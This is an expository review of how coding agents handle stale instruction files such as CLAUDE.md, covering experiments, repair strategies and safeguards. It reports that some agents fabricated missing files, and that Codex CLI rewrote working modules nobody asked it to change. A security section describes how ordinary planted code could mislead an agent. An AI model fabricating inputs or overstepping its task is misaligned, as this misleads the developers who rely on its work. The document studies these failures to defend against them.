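Instruction files contain both rules and descriptions, and an agent could treat the two differently when the code conflicts with them. A rule states what people should do, so code that violates it doesn't show that the rule is wrong. Code that contradicts a description does show that the description is wrong, or at least out of date. The agent would then trust the file about what the team wants and the code about how the project works.

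This policy works for the secrets case, because the agent obeys the prohibition however many modules break it. It also works for the test command, where "Run the stock tests" is a rule and the path is a reference that the agent can check. Mehtiyev and colleagues point out that an agent can detect a stale path, unlike a stale convention, without first deciding whether the file or the code is right. In the migration case, "Use the new stock interface" is a rule, so the agent uses the new interface.

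The instruction "Store prices as floating-point numbers" is the difficult case. It is worded as a rule, so an agent that goes by wording will follow it and introduce rounding errors. To avoid them, the agent has to recognise that the line describes how the code used to work.

An agent could check what the code looked like when someone added the line to the instruction file. If every module stored prices as floating-point numbers then and the team later converted them all, the line probably recorded the old practice. If most modules already used something else, the line's author was probably asking for a change, as in Ghimire and Damian's migrations.

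The same comparison could mislead the agent about a rule against logging secrets. Every module may have complied when the team wrote the rule, and a later commit may have added the log call that leaks the keys. The agent also has to check whether the team changed the code deliberately, and a safety rule should stay in force until someone explicitly withdraws it. This procedure is a plausible extension of Xu and Wu's proposal, but nobody has measured whether agents can carry it out.

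### What an agent can check

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Files and folders | Whether a path exists | Whether a missing path is a mistake |
| Commit history | When a line and the code changed, and where a folder went | Whether the team has abandoned a migration |
| Tests | Whether new code works with the old | Whether the team wants the convention |
| Linter and formatter settings | The style a tool enforces, and any exceptions | Rules that no tool enforces |

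Paths are the easiest claims to check, but a missing path isn't always an error. Ghimire and Damian's checker couldn't find about 5% of the 41,090 paths claimed in instruction files. In a sample of 180 missing paths, only 76 were real errors. The rest included placeholders, generated files, and text that wasn't a path in the repository.

Commit history makes the check much more accurate. Of 32 sampled cases where the path existed when the claim was written and later disappeared, 30 were real errors. Only 31% were real errors when the path had never existed while the claim was in the file. In 27 of the 76 real errors, a file with the same name existed elsewhere in the repository, so searching for the name is a sensible next step. An estimated 98% of path claims are correct, so an agent that checked a path would usually confirm it and continue.

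To find out how the program represents money, the agent can look for a test that specifies the expected value of a price. If a test requires 1999 for an item that costs $19.99, the program uses whole cents, and a function that returns 19.99 would break it. Such a test can settle which form works, which is all the agent needs to decide in this case. No comparable test exists for the migration, where both interfaces work.

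Code that appears to violate a rule may be exempt under the linter's settings. The checker flagged 51 dependency rules as already broken when they were written, but reviewers rejected 18 of these findings, often because the check had missed part of the rule's meaning, such as an exception in the linter's configuration. An agent that reads only the instruction file and the imports could make the same mistake and "repair" code the team had deliberately exempted.

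### Where the distinction breaks down

An agent can't reliably tell rules from descriptions by their grammar. One line in the study, shortened here, is "`pwndbg/dbg_mod/` never imports `aglib`". It reads like a description, and 30 imports contradicted it when it was new. An agent that checked it as a description would conclude it was false and might add another import. Ghimire and Damian treat it as a rule about how the project's parts should fit together. An agent could make the opposite mistake with "Use print() for progress messages", which is worded as a rule but may only record an old habit.

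Careful readers can disagree about such lines even with access to the repository. Ghimire and Damian had two language models label samples before human review. The models agreed on 94% of the missing paths, but on only 84% of the dependency rules that the checker flagged as already broken when written. For these rules, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66. The researchers say agreement was lower on the rules because labeling them depends on what the rule's author meant as well as on what the code contains.

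An agent that obeys rules will also keep running a style check that the team no longer wants. Choosing this policy means accepting this drawback, which is minor for an unnecessary check and more serious for a rule that requires bad code.

There are some conflicts that no check can settle. The agent should ask the user about these, if it recognises that it doesn't know which source to trust.

### Do agents stop when they lack a fact?

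Mohammadi and colleagues tested this by removing information that agents needed. Each task contained eight groups of Python files. Each group depended on a number stored in a separate file, and the agent had to copy that number into the code as a literal value. The researchers deleted the eight files that held these numbers and hid the tests, which would have revealed the answers.

A run counted as blocked if the agent's closing message said it couldn't proceed or asked for the missing value. It counted as fabrication if the agent created the missing file, and as proceeding otherwise.

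| Harness | Model | Blocked | Proceeded | Created the missing file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus | 8 of 8 runs | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Fable | 6 of 8 runs | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet | 2 of 8 runs | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku | 1 of 8 runs | 4 | 3 |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5 | 0 of 8 runs | 8 | 0 |
| OpenCode | GLM-5.2 | 0 of 6 runs | 6 | 0 |
| All | All | 17 of 46 runs | 26 | 3 |

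The four Claude models ran in the same harness, so the differences among them must come from the models or from chance. Each model had only eight runs, but Haiku's rate was similar in a separate set of 96 runs, where it reported being blocked 13.5% of the time. In half of those 96 runs, a placeholder included a note that the value had been withheld for a trial, which made no detectable difference.

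The result for GLM-5.2 is less certain. In a related experiment that also hid the tests, OpenCode searched outside the folder it was given, so the researchers excluded it. The same problem may have affected these six runs.

Guessing didn't help the agents. In a version where the researchers removed zero, two, four, six or all eight numbers, the median run passed 32, 24, 16, 8 and 0 tests respectively, failing the four tests that depended on each missing number.

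The experiment bears only indirectly on conflicts between a file and the code. An agent in a conflict has two candidates and can finish the task with either, so it may see less reason to stop than an agent without the number, which has nothing correct to write. Agents also have to notice a conflict, which is harder than noticing that a file is missing.

An agent can also report a conflict without stopping because of it. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code nearly always reported the conflict, but only after it had written the code. Mohammadi and colleagues show that some models will stop when they have no answer, but it is an open question whether the same models would stop when they have two conflicting answers.

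### When nobody can answer

Many agents run unattended, for example overnight or on a server that starts them whenever someone files a bug report. Xu and Wu ran both agents unattended. If an unattended agent asks a question, the run ends or is delayed until somebody reads the question, so q in the formula above is much larger.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company wants its models to handle incomplete instructions in such work. A model should fill in details on its own but control its effects on the outside world. It should avoid irreversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the goal, and prevent bad surprises. It also has to balance these precautions against finishing the task quickly and well.

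In the hard cases, this guidance favors whichever option is easier to undo. If the agent uses the new interface in one new module and the team has abandoned the migration, someone has to change a few lines. A leaked API key is much harder to undo, because copies of the log may already exist, so the agent should follow the rule. Prices need more care. A new function is easy to change, but if it has already saved thousands of prices in the wrong form, someone has to repair the data too. An agent that can't determine which form is right should leave stored data alone.

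In Xu and Wu's experiment, Codex CLI went against this advice by rewriting working modules when nobody had asked it to resolve the conflict.

Instead of guessing or abandoning the whole task, an unattended agent could finish the parts of a feature that the conflict doesn't affect and put the open question at the top of its final report. In a similar situation, when Mohammadi and colleagues removed half of the numbers, the median run still passed all the tests that didn't depend on the missing numbers.

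### The security objection

Letting repository content overrule instructions may make an agent easier to mislead. Developers train models to give tool output low priority as a defence against prompt injection. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people through plausible stories, more than simple commands to ignore earlier instructions.

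An attacker might not need to plant an instruction to mislead a code-first agent, which has a standing instruction to follow the code when it conflicts with CLAUDE.md. Suppose CLAUDE.md requires every connection to verify the server's identity, but an outside contributor adds a module that connects to a supplier's server without doing so. The agent could copy the unsafe connection into the next module. A defence that looks for planted commands would miss the problem because the contributor's module contains only ordinary code.

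An attacker who can get a bad module past the reviewers may also be able to change CLAUDE.md, which usually lives in the same repository and has more influence on the agent. Agents that trust the file over the code therefore have a similar weakness to agents that trust the code. This argument doesn't apply to user-level instruction files, which are outside the repository, or to code from outside packages, which the team may never have reviewed.

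An agent that obeys rules and checks descriptions against the code limits what an attacker can do. It can use the code to correct its beliefs about where the tests are or which logging module the project uses, but not to lift a prohibition, authorize a command, or justify sending data elsewhere. The agent in the example would keep verifying the server's identity because that requirement is a rule.

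Even then, an attacker could add a folder of tests that always pass, and an agent looking for the missing test folder might run those instead. The agent can reduce this risk by checking the commit history to confirm that the original tests moved to the new folder, and by giving no weight to code from outside the project. None of the experiments on stale files included an attacker, so we don't know how much either precaution would help.

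## Repairing files and exposing conflicts

An agent with a good policy can work around a stale line, but it must do so in every session until somebody fixes the file. The main repairs differ in what they fix and in how much someone must know before making them.

| Repair | What it fixes | What it needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the line | The wrong guidance, and the gap it would leave | Someone who finds the line and knows the current answer | No run used the old path afterwards |
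| Delete the line | The wrong guidance | Someone who finds the line | Most runs avoided the old path, but some agents guessed it |
| State that the code takes precedence | Conflicts over conventions, in every project at once | Code that is right | Choices matching the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4% |
| Move the rule into a linter, test or hook | Violations, whatever the model decides | A rule that a program can check | Small trials |
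| Make agents report conflicts | The user's ignorance of the problem | A reader who acts on the report | Agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs that asked for it |

A precedence sentence works without anyone finding the stale line first. Xu and Wu point out that it takes effect in every task, whereas a checker helps only when someone runs it. But each developer has to add the sentence, unless the harness's makers put the rule in the system prompt, which Xu and Wu recommend but didn't test. The wrong line also stays in the file, and the sentence can mislead agents where the code breaks a sound rule, so it is most useful as protection until the team corrects the file.

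### Correct the line or delete it

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that a stale standard is worse than none, which seems to be a reason to delete it. But Mehtiyev and colleagues advise maintainers to correct a stale line rather than delete it.

The two conclusions can both be true, because the first compares a wrong line with no line and the second compares a correct line with no line. In both experiments, a correct line worked best, followed by no line and then a stale line. So deleting a wrong line usually helps, and correcting it helps more.

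Deleting an instruction is the right repair when no correct version exists, as with the rsyslog style check that the team no longer wanted. It also makes sense when nobody can determine the current convention, or when a formatter already enforces the convention.

Results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that a team shouldn't replace a written rule with a code example. In 240 runs, they asked agents to extend a service whose endpoints all used the opposite of the convention the user wanted. Agents adopted the wanted convention in none of 60 runs without guidance, 38 of 60 with only a code example, and 59 of 60 with only a written rule that gave it priority. For ID format, GPT-6 Sol followed the example in all 15 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

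Every copy of the line also has to be corrected, so Mehtiyev and colleagues changed every mention of the old path in a project's instruction files.

### Finding the stale line

Maintainers with little time could start with the commands that almost every task uses, as Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest, because agents act on those most often. A short script can find missing paths. This one extracts everything in CLAUDE.md that looks like a path and prints whatever doesn't exist:

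```
grep -oE '[A-Za-z0-9_.-]+(/[A-Za-z0-9_.-]+)+' CLAUDE.md | sort -u |
while read -r path; do
  test -e "$path" || echo "missing: $path"
done
```

If the warehouse project's file still contains "Run `pytest tests/stock`" after that folder has moved, the script prints `missing: tests/stock`. `git log -- tests/stock` then lists the commits that changed the folder, including the one that moved it.

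The script would also report "and/or" as a missing path. To filter out false alarms when they searched for their cases, Mehtiyev and colleagues had their script keep only paths that had once existed. Claude and Codex then each reviewed whether the flagged line still presented the path as current. This review is needed for a line such as "We moved the tests out of `tests/stock` in July", which is correct even though the folder is gone.

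The same method doesn't work for "Use print() for progress messages". `print` is part of Python, so it always exists. A script could count the calls to `print` and `logger.info`, but it would first need a way to identify which calls report progress. Even if it found that every module uses `logging`, someone would still have to decide whether the file or the code is wrong. Treude and Baltes also note that team conventions written in ordinary language are hard to turn into queries on the code. References, which a path check can test, were the least common kind of statement in Zarzycki's census.

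A language model can check more kinds of statement, but it misses many errors. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) tested this on a personal repository of notes and Python scripts that three agent tools edited daily. The owner had a model audit the documentation every month, using only tools that read files and history. The test ran this audit on a copy of the repository with 47 real stale statements and 20 planted errors. On average, a run with Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half of the known errors, and at least 93% of what it reported was correct. An earlier model audit had already found 22 of the 47 real errors, so the test favoured errors that models are good at finding.

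Treude and Baltes propose combining the two methods. A program would identify the missing name, and a model would then read the version history and suggest the current one. Researchers could score the suggestions against renames recorded in the history. The first step can already run in continuous integration, where a server checks each proposed change.

### Four safeguards

Mehtiyev and colleagues proposed but did not test four safeguards against the failure in pyflow, where a test command for a missing folder appeared to succeed.

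The harness could flag missing paths when it loads the instruction file. The agent would then have a warning in its context that `tests/stock` no longer exists before it tried the command. Any false alarm would also enter the context in every session, so it would be better to flag only missing paths that appear in the version history.

Turning on `pipefail` in the shell would make `pytest tests/stock | tail -n 20` return pytest's error code instead of `tail`'s zero. Mehtiyev and colleagues caution that this doesn't help when the agent hides the error. Haiku often discarded error messages, so even if the harness had marked the call as failed, the model might not have seen why. The option can also cause false alarms with `head`, which closes the pipe once it has enough lines and can make the preceding program stop with an error.

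An agent could treat "no tests ran" as a failure, which would work even without the exit code as long as the message is still in the output. It wouldn't help if someone had left one old test in `tests/stock`, because that test would pass and the agent would have to notice that one test is too few.

Finally, an agent that works around a missing path could mention it in the final report and propose the one-line fix. This safeguard has the least direct support of the four. No report in the 732 runs proposed a correction, but nobody had asked for one. When Xu and Wu asked for every inconsistency to be reported, they got a report each time. In their study of AI contribution rules, Yang and colleagues found that agents follow instructions that extend their work much more readily than instructions that undo it. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex always ran verification checks when told to, and proposing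 a fix extends the work in the same way.

Mohammadi and colleagues suggest a log that might help when the final report omits the problem. Before each edit, the agent would record the facts it relies on and the file version each came from. A reviewer could then trace a wrong step to an outdated line. But the log would show only what the agent claims to rely on, so someone would have to verify those claims.

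Xu and Wu advise teams to use the reported conflicts to correct their files. No study has tracked whether teams do this.

### Rules that a program enforces

The warehouse team could delete the line about `print()` and set its linter to reject new calls to `print`. An agent that added one would get an error and could fix the call before the user saw the code. The linter rule can go stale too, but somebody would probably notice when it rejected code the team wanted, whereas a stale line in CLAUDE.md causes no error.

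There is some evidence that executable checks work better than written instructions. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites ContextCov as raising compliance from 67.0% to 88.3% by turning instructions into checks. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also replayed five of the agents' past mistakes in copies of the repository, with and without the fix that followed each one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted each task three times per condition and finished four of the five.

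In three of those four, the mistake didn't return even without the fix. In the fourth, the agent added a new skill file without updating the number of skills in the documentation, and only an automatic check before each commit prevented this mistake. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept overestimating how long tasks would take despite a written rule. Three runs per condition are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that some rules become unnecessary as the model improves, while documentation still goes out of date when the project changes.

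Each kind of staleness needs its own check. After Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check for files that must change together, outdated counts appeared. Once a check covered those, references to retired scripts appeared. Each new kind appeared within one to nine days.

No study has yet directly compared written security rules with enforced ones. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tried to, by testing four coding agents with a rules file and with a gate that blocks forbidden actions. The author concludes that the file was only advice, but a script error applied the gate to runs that should have had none, and the agents rarely attempted forbidden actions anyway. With the file, Codex CLI's score on hidden tests fell by a third, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

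The main argument for hooks is therefore that the harness runs them whether or not the model follows its instructions. They suit rules such as "never run `git reset --hard`", because a program can detect that command, but a rule such as "keep functions easy to read" has to stay in the instruction file.

### Prohibitions and positive instructions

A team revising its file also has to choose which of its sound rules to keep. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* that prohibitions help agents and positive instructions tend to harm them.

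The researchers collected 679 rule files from GitHub and ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues. They ran the agent on every issue three times without rules and kept the 58 issues it solved once or twice, because rules were unlikely to change the result on the others. In later runs, they changed only the contents of CLAUDE.md.

The agent solved 50.0% of the 58 issues without rules and between 56.9% and 63.8% with seven kinds of rule file. Randomly chosen files and rules selected by the researchers both reached 63.8%. Rules for the wrong field, such as React rules for Python projects, reached 58.6%. Zhang and colleagues infer that having instructions makes the agent more careful, almost regardless of their content.

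The evidence for this is weak. None of the seven differences is statistically significant on its own, so the argument depends on all seven being in the same direction (p = 0.008). But all seven share one baseline, and if that baseline was low by chance, every rule file would look good. In a second experiment on the same issues, the average success rate without rules was 60.3%, which removes most of the gain. Success rates in that experiment stayed between 59% and 67% for files with up to 50 rules, so a team has little reason to delete sound lines just to shorten a file.

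To compare individual rules, the researchers removed them one at a time from a file of 18 and tested the effect on 35 issues. They counted a rule as helpful or harmful if removing it changed the success rate by more than five percentage points.

| Effect | Rules |
|---|---|
| Helpful | Don't refactor unrelated code; don't install new dependencies; don't modify unrelated files |
| Harmful | Read the test files; follow the existing code style; handle edge cases; preserve backward compatibility |
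| Little effect | The other 11 |

All the helpful rules are prohibitions and all the harmful ones are positive instructions, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.029). But the pattern disappears if the threshold is ten points instead of five. Only the rule against refactoring had a significant effect by itself. Removing it caused a 20-point drop, which would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing 18 rules. When the agent received only the rule against new dependencies, it failed 4 of 17 issues that it normally solved, one of the worst results for any rule. The paper's title therefore overstates its results.

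The study also left out project-specific lines, which made up 64.9% of the rules it collected and are the most likely to go stale. Prohibitions can also go stale. For example, Supabase's outdated skill file told agents to avoid React 19 patterns.

The instruction "follow the existing code style" doesn't go stale when the code changes, but it appeared to do harm. That effect wasn't significant (p = 0.18), and matching style didn't count toward passing the benchmark's tests. A team that cares about consistent code still has good reason to keep the instruction.

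### Refining the file with test tasks

Instead of judging lines by their wording, a team could test the file on sample tasks and revise it where the agent fails. Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, automated this. They began with a summary of each project's structure and some general advice, and then repeated four steps for three to five rounds:

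1. A model invents ten small bug-fix tasks for the project.
2. It attempts each one in a single reply, using the current guidance.
3. It judges each attempt and proposes edits to the guidance.
4. It combines the proposals, and a program applies at most five edits and keeps the guidance within 3,000 characters.

Over four trials on SWE-bench Verified, the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 33.0% of issues with the refined guidance, 28.3% with the initial version and 25.5% with none. The refined guidance's lead over each alternative was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

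The improvement came from the agent producing a testable change more often, in 56.2% of cases with refined guidance and 41.7% without guidance. Roughly the same share of testable changes was correct either way. Shepard and Albrecht think the guidance helps the agent find the right file, for example when an issue names a public function but the bug is in an internal module. They haven't tested this by removing the lines about file structure. The refined guidance was also 63% longer than the initial version, so length may have contributed.

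The method has two practical drawbacks. In a single trial with a limit of 50 steps, the refined guidance did worse than the initial version (23.4% against 29.8%), probably because its longer procedure left too few steps for the fix. The guidance also transferred poorly between models. The success rate of Nemotron, a model similar in size to Qwen, fell from 28.4% without guidance to 13.2% with Qwen's guidance, and Nemotron often described what it would do instead of running commands. A team that tunes a file for one model may have to tune it again when it switches models, and a shared AGENTS.md may suit some agents better than others.

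Refinement also doesn't guarantee that the file is accurate. The model has no tools during these rounds, so it can't run a command to see whether it works. For Django, a Python web framework, the procedure added a line that names a test in `django/core/tests/test_checks.py`. Django keeps its tests in a top-level `tests` folder, so the model probably invented that path. Checking after each round that the file's paths exist would catch such errors.

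### Who should edit the file

Anthropic asks Claude Code users to review their instruction files periodically and remove outdated lines. Xu and Wu object that this depends on someone noticing which lines are wrong, which is difficult in a large project. Treude and Baltes recommend treating instruction files as code and reviewing them together with changes that rename or delete something. This seems better, because whoever moves `tests/stock` knows the new location and can correct CLAUDE.md in the same pull request.

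An agent that has just worked around a stale path knows the correct one, so it could fix the file itself and spare later sessions the same search. But it may misjudge which source is wrong. Suppose the warehouse file contains the sound rule "Store prices as whole cents", but one contributor's code uses decimal fractions. If an agent changes the rule to match that code, every later session will load the mistake. The file and the code will also agree, removing the conflict that might have alerted a reviewer.

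There is little evidence on files that agents help maintain. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a team that added a rule to a shared instruction file after each kind of error. None of those errors recurred in 11 recorded sessions. New rules immediately reached every tool that read the file, but a wrong rule would spread just as quickly. The paper also has no comparison without the rules, and in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays, most of the old mistakes did not recur even without their fixes.

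Research on agents that revise their own harness gives further reason for caution. According to Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's review of that work, a change can break behavior that used to work. Testing each edit on earlier tasks reduces this risk. The review also reports that automatic revisions often fit the tasks used to develop them but do no better than simple methods on new ones.

In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's own repository, agents could add log entries freely but needed the owner's approval to edit a rule. Approval protects against a bad edit only if the owner reads the edit. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a finding that users approve 93% of the permission prompts they see, so a quick yes-or-no prompt may offer little protection. A separate pull request that shows the old line, the new line and the reason for the change would make a careless approval less likely.

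*AgentGuard* (2026) generates rules from agents' past failures. Each rule specifies when it applies, what to avoid, any exceptions and what to do instead. It also links to the evidence behind it, so a maintainer could check whether the original reason still holds before deleting the rule.

How much freedom an agent should have to edit an instruction file depends on the kind of line it is changing. An agent can reasonably draft a correction to an outdated path for quick review, because a script can check that the new folder exists and that the version history records the move. A change to a team rule should come from someone who knows what the team decided, since a script can't verify that.
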